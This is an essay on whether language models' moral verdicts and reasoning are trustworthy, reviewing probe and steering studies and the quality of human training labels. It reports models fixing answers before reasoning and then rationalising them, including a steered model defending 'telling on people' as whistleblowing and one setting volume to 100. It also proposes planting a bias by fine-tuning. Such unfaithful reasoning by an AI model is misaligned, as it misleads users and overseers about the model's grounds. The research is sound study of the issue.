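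## Whether reasoned verdicts come closer to rational intuition

Sidgwick wanted people to confirm an apparent intuition by careful reflection before trusting it. A model's reasoning before a moral verdict could serve as this kind of check, but not if the model has settled on the verdict before writing anything. In that case the reasoning only defends the verdict, as Haidt thinks most human moral reasoning does. Researchers have looked for such early answers in models' activations.

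### Whether the answer comes first

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, tested five small models, with 1.5 to 9 billion weights, on yes-or-no questions. Some asked whether a sentence contained an anachronism, whether a statement about sport was plausible, or whether a conclusion followed from some premises. Others asked whether an action such as "keeping things clean" or "telling on people" was appropriate. Every prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:". They fitted a probe to the activations at the colon to predict the answer the model would give after reasoning.

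They scored the probe by its *AUC* (area under the curve). Suppose we pick at random one question that the model later answers "yes" and one that it later answers "no". The AUC is the probability that the probe gives the "yes" question the higher score. A probe that scores questions at random has an AUC of 0.5, and one that ranks every pair correctly has an AUC of 1.

The table gives the lowest and highest results among the five models. The last two columns come from a separate test on 50 correct answers per model and task. The researchers replaced the model's reasoning with an ellipsis, or with similar reasoning that led to the opposite answer, and counted how many answers changed.

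| Question | AUC before reasoning | Changed when reasoning removed | Changed by wrong reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the action appropriate? | 0.993–0.998 | 0–2% | 10–38% |
| Is there an anachronism? | 0.988–1.000 | 2–14% | 52–78% |
| Is the sports statement plausible? | 0.808–0.961 | 10–52% | 16–54% |
| Does the conclusion follow? | 0.688–0.878 | 0–20% | 18–40% |

On the questions about behaviour, the probes were almost perfect, and removing the reasoning changed almost nothing. Reasoning also did little for accuracy on these questions. Gemma 2 9B, the largest model, matched the human labels 89.8% of the time without reasoning and 88.6% with it. On logic, reasoning raised its accuracy from 65.4% to 89.6%.

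Removing the reasoning shows only that a model can answer without it. The model may still work out the answer during the forward pass that produces it. This could be why removing the reasoning changed few answers on logic, even though the probes there were much weaker. But for the questions about behaviour, both tests suggest that the models had something close to an answer before they reasoned. This is unsurprising, since people don't need to deliberate about whether keeping things clean is appropriate. The results may be different for harder cases like Footbridge.

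Cox and colleagues then steered the models by adding the probe's direction to their activations while the models wrote. This often reversed the answer, and more reliably than adding a random direction of the same size. Sometimes the written reasons changed to fit the new answer. One model originally judged "telling on people" inappropriate, but when steered towards "yes", it wrote that telling on people is another name for whistleblowing, and commendable. In other cases a model gave accurate premises and then drew a conclusion that contradicted them.

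This looks like rationalisation, but the researchers steered the model throughout its response, including the tokens that gave the answer. They accept that steering may have pushed the model towards an answer directly instead of changing an earlier decision. They also tried GPT-OSS 20B, which OpenAI trained to reason before answering. The probes were considerably weaker on every task except anachronisms, and steering had a negligible effect. Reasoning may therefore contribute more to the answers of models trained to reason, though this evidence comes from only one such model.

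### Early decisions in reasoning models

*Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) did find early decisions, though not moral ones, in two other reasoning models. The models chose whether to use a software tool, such as a weather service, or reply without it. Before a model had written any reasoning, probes predicted its choice with an AUC above 0.9 for both models on both sets of questions. The choice a probe read off at this point matched its reading at the end of the reasoning more than 80% of the time, so the reasoning usually confirmed the early decisions but may have changed a substantial minority of them.

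Steering reversed between 7% and 79% of the decisions, depending on the model and the questions. In one case, a user asked for the song "Baby Shark", but the only tool available changed the volume. Without steering, the model replied that it couldn't play music. With steering towards using a tool, it identified the same problem but rationalized that the user might want the volume changed, and set it to 100.

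The reasoning may still have affected the model's decisions. When the researchers steered Qwen3-4B at full strength towards using a tool, they reversed 62% of its decisions on one set of questions with reasoning on and 29% with it off. On the other set, the figures were 53% and 27%. If the reasoning had no effect, turning it on should not have made the steering so much more effective. The steering may have had more effect because it acted on more tokens, but then at least part of that effect passed through the reasoning. An early leaning can also act through reasoning in people, as when someone who dislikes a job applicant reads his references looking for faults.

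### A readable answer and a settled decision

Probes can also mislead, because a model's activations have to carry information about the word it is about to write. For example, a model working out who owns a dog may be about to write "Maria can't be the owner". A probe that picks out "Maria" at that point has detected the next name in the text rather than the model's conclusion about who owns the dog.

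In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) fitted two probes at the same points, just before a model named a wrong candidate in an artificial puzzle. One probe predicted the name about to appear, and the other predicted the final answer. For Qwen3.5-4B, the first probe was right 97% of the time (chance was 23%), while the second was right only 22% of the time (chance was 19%).

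They also tested whether a probe could identify a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model's final answer early in its reasoning, using multiple-choice exam questions. A quarter of the way through the reasoning, the probe identified the final answer 29% of the time. Always guessing the most common letter would have been right 27% of the time, so they did not reproduce other researchers' finding that the answer can be decoded early. But their probe used only a short window of recent tokens, and one of the experiment's controls failed.

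Han and colleagues used a stronger probe on a different model, Qwen3-8B, and could identify the final answer before the reasoning had mentioned any of the options. On questions the model got wrong, the probe predicted the model's answer 80% of the time and the correct one about 12% of the time, so it was not just detecting which answer was correct. Some final answers can therefore be predicted early, but this depends on the model, the task and the probe, and an early prediction does not show when the model committed to its answer.

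These puzzle and exam results don't separate out moral questions. Of the three studies, only the one by Cox and colleagues includes anything like a moral task, and many of its questions may be as much about manners as morals. The warning about upcoming words also applies to that task. When the steered model defended "telling on people", its first sentence already contained the evaluation "commendable", so a probe at the colon could have been detecting an evaluation that the model was about to write. The removal test is somewhat reassuring, because it shows that the answer seldom depended on writing that first sentence.

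### Moral reasons and moral choices

The evidence on harder moral questions comes mostly from comparing models' written reasons with their choices. In the self-driving car dilemmas, Samway and colleagues classified about 53% of models' rationales as consequentialist when the models gave them before deciding, and 62% when they gave them afterwards.

The models made different choices in the two conditions, so the difference in their reasons does not show that the later explanations were rationalisations. A better comparison would keep the verdict fixed. Researchers could take a verdict that a model reached by reasoning, present it in a new conversation as the model's decision, and ask for an explanation. If such explanations regularly left out the considerations that had appeared in the reasoning, they would be a poor guide to how the model reached its verdicts.

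Samway and colleagues also found that how often a model cited a particular rationale was correlated with how often it saved the larger group, and that this correlation was generally stronger when the rationale came before the decision. We would expect this if earlier reasons had more influence on the decision. But the correlation is across models, and the researchers do not claim that the reasons caused the choices.

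In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models six moral dilemmas, including Heinz's, and had other models sort the responses into Kohlberg's six stages of moral development. The highest two stages, which are defined by appeals to abstract principles such as rights and social contracts, accounted for 86% of the responses. The researchers put the usual figure for people at around 20%. They suspect "moral ventriloquism", meaning that the models have learned the language of mature moral reasoning without going through the development that produces it in people.

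This phrase overstates the researchers' evidence that the models' reasons do not match their choices. Overall, reasons and choices were strongly associated (Cramér's *V* = 0.61, on a scale from 0 to 1). The mismatch appeared only in some models, most clearly GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B, which gave high-stage reasons for choices that the researchers considered more typical of lower stages. But Kohlberg's stages describe how someone justifies a choice, and people at the same stage can disagree about whether Heinz should steal the drug, so it is unclear what makes a choice itself "low-stage".

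A more direct test would be to check whether a model's stated principle supports its choice. If it writes that nobody may use a person merely as a means and then recommends pushing the man in Footbridge, its choice contradicts its principle, whatever stage its language belongs to. Kasat and colleagues propose a similar test that uses pairs of dilemmas in which the impressive-sounding answer is wrong.

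### Changes of ethical theory during reasoning

A model could also change its principles in the middle of its reasoning. In *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, Huang, Kwak and An (2026) had three models reason about 1,200 scenarios in four prescribed steps. The models identified the issue, considered intentions and context, looked at it from several perspectives, and reached a judgment. For each step, another model divided 100 points among five ethical theories, including Kantian deontology, utilitarianism and virtue ethics. The theory with the most points changed from one step to the next 55% to 58% of the time, and it stayed the same throughout in only 16% to 18% of responses.

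This is less chaotic than it sounds. The leading theory often had only about 35 of the 100 points, so a small change of emphasis could put another theory ahead. The prompt also included a request for several perspectives. A person can consider a promise, then the harm of keeping it, then what a decent friend would do, without contradicting herself. When Huang and colleagues made models use a single theory, the models' agreement with the human labels fell from 60.8% to 53.4%.

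Their persuasion experiment is more worrying. They took 40 of these responses from two models and challenged each in three ways: redescribing the case in terms of its consequences, appealing to authority and manipulating emotions. Models changed or modified their judgments after 88% of the challenges when the leading theory had varied during the reasoning, and after 68% when it had stayed the same. The difference is statistically significant (*p* = 0.015), but the test treated the three challenges to each response as independent, so the evidence is weaker than the *p*-value suggests. The high rates in both groups matter more than the difference between them. Appeals to authority changed 95% of judgments even when the reasoning had used one theory consistently.

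### What would count as a model's intuition

Even if a chain of thought did produce a model's verdict, the verdict would not be a rational intuition if the model derived it from premises it had written. For example, a model might write that breaking promises destroys trust, that destroying trust does harm, and that breaking this promise is therefore wrong. That verdict would be what Audi calls a conclusion of inference, however well justified it was.

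The closer analogue of an intuition is a claim that still seems right to the model after it has reflected, and that doesn't rest on an argument it has just given. Here, "seems right" can only mean that the model gives the claim a high probability when asked about it directly. Suppose a researcher asks a model whether "The fact that you promised to do something is a reason to do it" is true or false, and it gives "true" a probability of 55%. The model then writes that other reasons can outweigh a reason, and discusses a promise that everyone else has forgotten. When asked again, it gives "true" a probability of 95%.

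The researcher can find out what the increase depends on by editing the chain of thought. If the model had argued that promises matter because they create trust, she could replace that premise with its denial. A large fall in the probability would suggest that the model had inferred the claim. If the probability depended only on the remark that reasons can be outweighed, the reflection would instead have corrected a misreading of the claim, as it did for the woman who at first read it as "You must always keep your promises."

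If we remove a model's written reasoning and its answer stays the same, we have reason to doubt that the reasoning explains the answer. The answer would also stay the same if it came from a rational intuition, which does not depend on arguments, or from a gut reaction. It might also stay the same if the model had inferred it within a single forward pass. Some intuitionists would not accept a state as an intuition just because it is independent of arguments, since they also require real understanding or the conscious presentation of a proposition as true.

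Even without settling whether a model can meet those requirements, we can ask whether its verdicts pass Sidgwick's tests for apparent intuitions.

### Clarity

A model may be confident about a sentence with no single clear meaning. "Telling on people" could describe a child who reports a classmate for chewing gum or an engineer who reports faked safety inspections. The steered model defended telling on people by choosing the more favourable reading. A researcher should therefore replace such phrases with specific cases and check that the model's answers depend on the claim rather than its wording. Reversing "yes" and "no", as Himmelreich did, is a simple check of this kind, and GPT-4o-mini failed it.

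For a general principle, the researcher could test whether the model has what Audi calls adequate understanding. If a model agrees with "A promise is a reason to act" but also answers that nobody may ever break a promise, it has not distinguished a reason from an absolute duty, and its agreement is little evidence that it understands the principle.

### Reflection

Reasoning changed only 1% to 9% of verdicts in Madur's experiment. This stability counts in favour of the verdicts only if the reasoning could have changed them. Someone who is immediately certain that torturing a child for fun is wrong can still have a rational intuition, as long as she would have changed her mind if reflection had revealed a mistake. Likewise, a model's verdict is not suspect merely because the model reached it before reasoning.

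*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) counts reasoning as showing "early commitment" if it takes a side in the first third of the analysis, excluding any summary of the story, for example by calling one person selfish before considering the other side. A researcher could use this measure to find early verdicts and then check whether models ever abandon them when they find a good reason to later in the analysis.

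Models can change their answers, but often for bad reasons. In the experiment by Cox and colleagues, misleading rationales reversed 10% to 38% of correct answers about behaviour, and in the one by Huang and colleagues, appeals to authority changed nearly every judgment. Reflection should change a verdict in response to relevant facts and sound objections, but not in response to a false premise or a confident tone, so a model that changes its verdict after every argument fails as clearly as one that never does.

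### Consistency

Consistency is easier to test in models than in people, because a researcher can ask each question in a new conversation, where the model will not remember its earlier answers. For example, she could ask separately for each of the three judgments about Singer's drowning child and the child far away, then ask whether any difference besides distance matters.

If the answers conflicted, she could show the model all of them and ask it to revise them, then repeat this with the answers in different orders. If the model dropped whichever answer came last, the revision would depend on the order. A revision that stayed the same across orders would be more like reflective equilibrium, though Kauppinen's example of a brainwashed person shows that a coherent set of beliefs can still be badly wrong.

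Using similar language in every case is not evidence of consistency, because two appeals to human dignity can support incompatible principles. Kasat and colleagues found that each model's responses stayed at nearly the same stage across the six dilemmas, and took this as a sign that the models were not responding to the differences between the dilemmas. That conclusion is too strong, since a person might also appeal to rights in every dilemma and still reach well-considered verdicts.

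### Independent agreement

Sidgwick's remaining condition, agreement, is the hardest for models to meet. Agreement among people supports a judgment partly because they could have made different mistakes. Models learn from much of the same text, and developers often train them to prefer similar answers, so they may agree because they share a mistake. Agreement among Sinnott-Armstrong's hundred thermometers would likewise be less reassuring if one machine had calibrated them all.

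A standard formula shows how much this can matter. Suppose *n* models give numerical moral ratings, their errors are equally large on average, and *ρ* is the correlation between the errors of any two. The average of their ratings is then only as precise as the average of this many independent ones:

> *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

If the errors of 13 models had a correlation of 0.8, the models would count as only 13/(1 + 12 × 0.8), or about 1.2, independent models. Adding more models of the same kind could not raise this above 1.25. The value 0.8 is invented. Nobody can measure the correlation directly on moral questions without knowing the right answers. Researchers could measure it on factual questions, but models may share errors about facts more or less often than errors about ethics.

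Kasat and colleagues tested 13 models from six developers, and all of them had average stages between 5 and 6. The researchers attribute this to later training on human preferences, although they have only correlations to support this. Whatever the cause, the similarity is a reason not to count each model as independent evidence. A model's agreement with people is not independent evidence either, because the model learned from what people wrote.

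Disagreement between similar models can be more informative than agreement. If two models with much the same training reach opposite verdicts, and repeated sampling shows that the difference isn't chance, at least one verdict probably depends on something accidental about the model that gave it. More independent agreement would require models trained on text from different cultures and periods, with different people grading their answers. Agreement among people, such as Sidgwick's educated Englishmen, has a milder version of the same problem.

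### A test with a planted distortion

Researchers usually cannot tell whether reasoning has corrected a moral verdict, because they disagree about which verdict is correct. They could avoid this problem by biasing verdicts with something that everyone would agree is irrelevant. Wheatley and Haidt did something similar when they used hypnosis to make people feel disgust at an ordinary word.

For example, a researcher could train a copy of a model to condemn people in green coats more readily. She would train it on many short stories with one-word verdicts, taken from the original model but changed to condemn more of the people in green. She would train a second copy on the same stories with the original verdicts unchanged, to show whether the extra training had changed anything else. She would then test both copies on pairs of new stories that differed only in the colour of the coat.

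The size of the distortion is the difference between the probabilities of "wrong" in the two versions. She would measure it in the immediate verdicts, after the model had reasoned, and after it had merely restated the story at the same length. Other pairs would differ in something that does matter, such as whether the owner of a borrowed car had given permission. These are necessary because reasoning might simply make the model reluctant to condemn anyone, which would reduce every difference. A good result might look like this, with invented figures:

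| What differs between the stories | Immediate verdicts | After restating | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour of the coat | 40 points | 38 points | 10 points |
| Owner's permission | 70 points | 69 points | 72 points |

Here reasoning would have removed three quarters of the distortion and kept the morally relevant difference. The written reasons would help interpret the result. The model might write that the coat does not matter, or correct the verdict without mentioning the coat. If the distortion remained, the model might invent a fault to justify it, such as that the person in green had seemed careless, which would resemble the steered model's defence of "telling on people". It might also write that it had no reason and still answer "wrong", like Haidt's dumbfounded participants.

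A researcher could also plant the distortion by steering. They would add a direction associated with disapproval while the model reads the story, and stop before it begins to reason. In the experiments by Cox and colleagues and by Esakkiraja and colleagues, the steering continued while the model wrote, so any attempt to correct the answer had to overcome it. Stopping earlier would give the model a fairer chance to correct the distortion, though the distortion could still influence the verdict because later tokens draw on the activations from the story.

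Success with green coats would show that reflection can change an early verdict, but it would be an easy case because the model's original training would have given it plenty of material for recognising that clothes are morally irrelevant. Prejudices that are common throughout the training text come with arguments in their favour, and a model that has learned both may use the arguments to defend the verdict. The researcher could test this by also training a second copy on essays that explain why people who wear green deserve suspicion. If reasoning removed the distortion from the first copy but strengthened it in the second, reflection would be correcting isolated quirks while reinforcing mistakes that the model had learned to justify.

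## Quick and considered human judgments as training labels

Developers can also try to prevent a model's moral mistakes by choosing more carefully which human judgments, or *labels*, they train it on. A *snap label* is a moral judgment someone gave quickly, and a *deliberated label* is one someone gave after reflecting, discussing the case or stating reasons. These don't correspond exactly to gut reactions and rational intuitions, since a quick judgment can rest on earlier reflection and a slow one may only defend a first reaction.

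### Three early datasets

The Moral Machine, the website about self-driving cars, showed visitors 13 dilemmas per session. Each dilemma had two pictures, one for each thing the car could do, and visitors clicked on one. Anyone could take part, and nobody had to give a reason. The researchers averaged across visitors who disagreed, estimating how much each feature of the characters, such as their age, changed how often visitors spared them. Visitors could take as long as they liked, but the researchers gave quick and slow choices equal weight.

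Dan Hendrycks and colleagues released the ETHICS dataset in 2020. For its section on everyday morality, crowdworkers (people paid to do small online tasks) wrote short scenarios, and other crowdworkers judged whether the narrator had done something clearly wrong. Longer scenarios came from the Reddit forum that Saim and Jiang also used. The researchers kept only posts with at least 100 votes and 95% agreement, so they handled disagreement mostly by discarding disputed cases. This is reasonable for testing whether a model knows what nearly everyone believes. But neither Switch nor Footbridge would meet that standard, and a model trained only on clear cases learns little about how to weigh competing considerations.

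*Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) describes Delphi, a model that researchers first released in 2021 and trained to predict people's moral judgments. According to the paper, the training data consist of 1.7 million judgments, mainly from educated white crowdworkers in the United States. The judgments came from existing datasets, including 21,000 from ETHICS, so the training data kept each dataset's treatment of disagreement. The situations are often only a few words long, like "helping a friend spread fake news". On new examples, Delphi's answers matched the crowdworkers' labels 92.8% of the time. It answered that throwing a meatball is rude, that killing a bear is wrong, that killing one to save a child is okay, and that killing one to please a child is wrong.

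Jiang and colleagues base their approach on Rawls's 1951 paper because he too wanted to find patterns in many people's judgments of particular cases. But Rawls wanted considered judgments, made after inquiring into the facts, and a crowdworker who reads "killing a bear" can't do that. Jiang and colleagues accept that crowdworkers may share prejudices, and suggest correcting a model like Delphi with general principles, as in reflective equilibrium. That could remove some errors, but the process would still start from judgments that aren't the kind Rawls described.

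Labels like these are better suited to predicting what people will say than to deciding what is right. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) makes this objection to Delphi. A model that fits its data well should give roughly the answers we would get by polling the people who supplied the labels, and we have no reason to expect more. A verdict without a reason also reveals little about the principle behind it. *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (2022) points out that a utilitarian and a deontologist would probably both say that killing four people is worse than killing one.

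### From preferences to rewards

Developers of general-purpose models more often ask people to compare answers. Suppose a user asks whether to tell a friend that her husband is having an affair, and a model writes two replies, A and B. Labellers choose the one they prefer. The *reward model*, the second model that developers train to predict human grades, learns a score *r* for each reply. The usual formula is:

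> probability that a labeller prefers A = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*r*(A) − *r*(B))))

If 60% of labellers prefer A, the best-fitting difference between the scores is about 0.4. If 90% do, it is about 2.2.

The scores depend on how often labellers choose each reply, not on why they choose it. If 60% of labellers are certain that A is better and 40% are certain that B is, the reward model learns the same difference in score between A and B as it would if every labeller were torn and chose A 60% of the time. These situations call for different responses, because the first is a real moral disagreement, while the labellers in the second might settle on an answer if they had longer to think.

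By 2025 and 2026, leading developers were combining human comparisons with written principles and feedback from other models. Anthropic introduced one such method, constitutional AI, in 2022. A model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles. A model also uses those principles to choose between answers, replacing some human comparisons. Anthropic published a much longer constitution for Claude in January 2026. OpenAI publishes a similar document, the Model Spec, and has trained models to reason from written safety rules before answering.

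A written principle can result from long deliberation, but usually by a small number of people. Quick human judgments still influence these models through the remaining comparisons and the text the models first learned from.

Developers can also train one model on another's reasoning. In *Structured Moral Reasoning in Language Models* (Chakraborty, Wang and Jurgens, 2025), large models wrote out their reasoning and a verdict on moral scenarios, and smaller models learned to reproduce both. The researchers report that this passed moral competence on to the smaller models. However, they measured competence by agreement with the labels in existing datasets, including part of ETHICS, so a model could score higher by getting better at predicting those labels.

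### Asking the same person again

Researchers usually ask each person about a case only once, which assumes that she would give the same answer on another day. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, tested this assumption. They showed people pairs of imaginary patients and asked which one should get the only available kidney. Participants could take part in ten sessions over two weeks, with 60 pairs in each. Six pairs appeared in every session, with the patients and their details in varying order. The researchers analysed the answers of 19 people in a first study and 52 in a second, which included this pair:

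| | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life gained | 25 | 20 |
| Elderly dependents | 2 | 1 |
| Years on the waiting list | 5 | 7 |
| Weekly hours of work afterwards | 10 | 30 |
| Weight | Normal | Overweight |

Patient A was favoured in 63% of answers. On average, people gave the answer they chose less often 14% of the time. Across the pairs that divided participants in the two studies, this rate ranged from 10% to 14%, although the paper's summary gives 10% to 18%. It was 1% or less on pairs where nearly everyone agreed.

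These percentages understate how often a person's answers would differ between two surveys. If someone gives her usual answer 86% of the time, and each answer is independent of the last, two of her answers will differ 24% of the time (2 × 0.86 × 0.14).

Most of the changes don't seem to have been slips. In the second study, participants saw a confirmation window after each choice and went back in fewer than 2% of cases. The unusual answers weren't especially hasty either. On one pair, they took 13.7 seconds on average, compared with 9.1 seconds for a person's usual answer. People were least consistent when their other choices implied that they gave the two patients nearly equal priority.

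Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, ran a similar study with 404 people who completed at least three sessions. Participants departed from their usual answer about 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair. Those who took longer on the repeated pairs were slightly less consistent, even after the researchers adjusted for each pair's estimated difficulty.

People take longer over hard cases, and the researchers could estimate difficulty only from each person's other choices, so this does not establish that deliberation makes moral judgments unstable. In the earlier study, half of the answers to the repeated pairs took six seconds or less. Neither study provides much evidence about someone who spends an afternoon on a case. They do show that response time is a poor way to identify deliberated labels, because a slow answer may come from someone who is still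 undecided.

Some changes might be improvements. Participants who answered the repeated pairs consistently tended to rely on fewer features in later sessions. They may have been getting tired, in which case a developer should prefer their earlier answers, or they may have worked out what mattered to them, which would make the later answers better. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone cannot show which explanation is right and that researchers need to ask people for their reasons.

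The instability also made people harder to predict. When the researchers trained a separate model on each person's choices, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group than for the most stable one. Some of this error is unavoidable because no model can reliably predict answers that a person gives at random.

Sacrificial dilemmas give similar results. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* (Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2023), 288 people rated the same six dilemmas twice, six to eight days apart. On average, 14% of ratings switched to the other side of the scale. The rate was 8% for the transplant case, 10% for Footbridge and 20% for the least stable dilemma.

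Most participants returned for a third round, and those who had reversed a judgment were more likely to reverse it again. The researchers take this as evidence that people had not changed their minds for good reasons, since such changes should last. They are probably right about many of the changes, but a rough calculation from the reported odds suggests that only about a third of the reversed judgments flipped back, so the rest could include some real changes of mind. When asked, 16% of participants said that reflection or discussion had changed their view of at least one dilemma.

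People's moral judgments can depend on how researchers ask for them as well as when. In *Moral preference reversals*, Landy, Lemli and colleagues report six studies with 719 participants in which people's ranking of two acts could reverse depending on the task used to elicit it. A developer might therefore train a model to prefer one act by collecting ratings, or the other by collecting choices from the same people.

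### Majority votes and shared bias

The standard remedy for unreliable labels is to ask several people and use the majority answer. Suppose a question has a correct answer and three labellers each independently have an 80% chance of giving it. All three are right with probability 0.8³, or 0.512. Exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.8² × 0.2, or 0.384. The majority is therefore right 89.6% of the time.

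This works only if the labellers tend to make different mistakes. Suppose that on some questions they share a prejudice, such as trusting people who speak as they do, and that it reduces each labeller's chance of being right to 30%:

| Number of labellers | Majority right, no shared bias (80% each) | Majority right, shared bias (30% each) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 30.0% |
| 3 | 89.6% | 21.6% |
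| 5 | 94.2% | 16.3% |
| 11 | 98.8% | 7.8% |

With the shared bias, adding labellers makes the majority more reliably wrong. If a milder bias left each labeller right 60% of the time, the majority of a large enough group would nearly always be right. But this bias would still affect a reward model, which learns from the percentages. With enough labellers, the difference in scores would settle at about 0.4, instead of 1.4 without the bias.

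Researchers can sometimes turn a shared bias into one that affects labellers differently. If everyone reads Footbridge before Switch, the order pushes all their answers about Switch in the same direction. If half of them read Switch first, the order no longer pushes everyone's answers the same way. Researchers can easily randomise the order of questions, but not the society in which a labeller grew up. To reduce bias from that source, developers need labellers from different backgrounds, or a way for labellers to notice and correct their mistakes.

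### Judging the reasoning

Researchers can use more considered judgments by asking experts what good reasoning about a case would include. For *MOREBENCH* (2025), 53 people with training or professional experience in moral philosophy wrote criteria for 1,000 scenarios. In one, a friend has cooked an unappealing meal to show that they care, and the user wonders whether to force it down. The scenarios have 23,018 criteria in total, with at least 20 each. An expert gave each criterion a weight from −3 (critically detrimental) to +3 (critically important), and a second expert reviewed the list and could change it. A model's score rises when its reasoning meets a criterion with a positive weight and falls when it meets one with a negative weight.

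The researchers checked whether the criteria favoured one verdict over another. For 30 cases, one group of experts wrote good arguments for one conclusion and another group wrote good arguments for the opposite one. The average scores were 0.53 and 0.55, not a significant difference. Thirty cases are too few to rule out a small bias, but the criteria seem to measure something other than the verdict. Models' scores on mathematics and coding tests did not predict their scores on these criteria.

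*MOREBENCH* evaluates finished models. Developers could also train models on its criteria, but the criteria may then stop being a useful measure of those models. Nearly 40% of the criteria concern identifying relevant considerations, so a model could learn to list every consideration without weighing any of them. Longer answers already tend to score better on tests of this kind, so *MOREBENCH* also reports a score that corrects for length.

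The criteria may also be a poor test of rational intuition. They reward explicit, well-supported reasoning, but Ross did not think people need an argument to see that a promise matters morally. Someone who wrote only "You promised, and that matters" would have identified a consideration but might lose points for not supporting it. Criteria for identifying considerations fit Ross's view better than criteria for justifying them.

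In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar argue for a similar change throughout the field. They surveyed 69 papers evaluating language models' moral competence. Three quarters of these compared models' verdicts with a reference standard, such as crowdworkers' labels, but fewer than half asked models to justify their verdicts. Snoswell and colleagues object that reasonable people often disagree about moral questions, so there may be no single correct verdict. They would rather test whether a model's verdicts are reasonable and consistent, whether its reasoning is good, and whether users can get it to reason within different ethical frameworks. They also think better evaluations would help developers train better models.

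In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026) asked models and people to identify the morally relevant features of a case, weigh them, explain why they matter, reach a conclusion and say what else they would need to know. In a first experiment, 590 people compared pairs of responses to 12 published cases, and none of the six models did significantly worse than the human respondents on any of these tasks. The researchers then wrote new cases that hid the relevant features among irrelevant details, and several models were significantly worse than people at identifying those features.

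Whoever writes "helping a friend spread fake news" has already decided what matters in the situation, which is a strong reason not to rely on short, tidy scenarios. However, the people who compared the responses in the first experiment were ordinary survey participants, not experts, and their preferences may themselves have been snap judgments about which response sounded more thoughtful.

### How deliberation changes the labels

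The main argument for considered labels is that they may contain fewer mistakes. A labeller who has to explain her answer may realise that she has misread the case, and in a discussion, someone else may know a fact that she doesn't. For *The Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus* (2022), annotators attended lectures and practised before labelling which moral concerns a post expressed. When they disagreed early on, they discussed the posts and sometimes changed their labels. Their instructors also told them not to ignore their own beliefs just to agree more often. This was sensible, because people can reach agreement by giving in.

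But deliberation doesn't remove every bias, and it may move judgments in a particular moral direction. Schwitzgebel and Cushman's philosophers were still susceptible to order effects when they had time to reflect. Ng, Luke and Gawronski found that thinking about reasons made people more sensitive to moral norms. In 2022, Anita Keshmirian, Ophelia Deroy and Bahador Bahrami reported that group discussion had almost the opposite effect. People gave more utilitarian judgments when they had to agree on an answer in groups of four or five than when they answered alone, before or after the discussion.

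A developer who collects deliberated labels therefore also has to decide how people should deliberate. If one procedure favours norms and another favours outcomes, this choice could affect the model's moral views as much as the choice of labellers. The developer also has to decide whether to record the group's judgment or the one people give afterwards, since people in the group experiment partly returned to their own views once the group had broken up.

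### The case for snap labels

Snap labels are much cheaper than labels produced through discussion. At the $12 an hour that Keswani and colleagues paid, a ten-second answer costs about three cents. A 20-minute discussion among three people costs $12, enough for 360 snap labels. A developer with a fixed budget can therefore ask far more people for snap labels, including people who don't have time for a discussion.

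People who argue well may also have less influence over snap labels. Suppose a care worker and a law student read a letter in which a man asks his elderly mother to sign over her house. The care worker has seen many such families and immediately judges that he is bullying her, but can't point to the sentence that shows it. The law student explains fluently that the mother is free to refuse. If they have to agree on a label, the care worker may back down, although her judgment draws on more relevant experience. A snap label would preserve her judgment. Choosing experts for their ability to state reasons could also favor people who argue well, on a larger scale. The people who wrote the criteria for *MOREBENCH* were 74% men, and more than half were from the United States.

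This objection applies more to badly organised discussion than to deliberation itself. Researchers could record each person's answer privately before and after the discussion, and let people keep judgments they can't explain. They would then have both kinds of label and could see who had changed whose mind. Inviting people affected by the decision, as Rawls wanted, would also help.

The choice between quick and considered judgments also depends on the model's purpose. A company that wants to know whether customers will find an advertisement offensive needs their quick reactions, because customers won't deliberate about it. A model that advises people on what to do needs more than quick reactions. Kilov and colleagues draw a comparison with mathematics, where a system that perfectly predicted people's answers would also reproduce their common mistakes. The comparison is fair, though moral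 mistakes are harder to prove than mathematical ones.

For an adviser, it seems sensible to collect snap labels widely and reserve deliberation for the cases where it could make the most difference, including those on which people disagree or change their answers. On the kidney pairs where nearly everyone agreed, labels were already about 99% stable, so deliberation could remove very little noise. Developers should also reconsider some cases on which everyone agrees, particularly if the people affected are not among the labellers, because a shared prejudice can produce perfectly stable labels.

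### Comparing models trained on each

No published study appears to have trained otherwise identical models on snap and deliberated labels from the same people. Chakraborty and colleagues ran a related experiment, but its deliberation came from a larger model. We therefore don't know whether better human judgments would produce a noticeably better model, or whether the much greater number of snap labels would make up for their faults.

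Researchers could compare quick and considered judgments as training labels by asking people to judge a set of cases within ten seconds and again after a discussion, then training one copy of a model on each set of answers. They would also need a third copy, trained on the answers of people who judged the cases quickly both times, to show how much of the difference comes from asking again. To test the effect of cost, they could train a fourth copy on as many quick judgments as the money spent on the discussions could buy.

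The researchers couldn't use either set of labels to compare the copies, since each copy would probably score better on the labels it was trained on. They could instead test the copies on pairs of stories like those about the green coat and the borrowed car. New participants could also compare the copies' advice without knowing which copy had written it, but the researchers would then have to decide how long to let those participants think.
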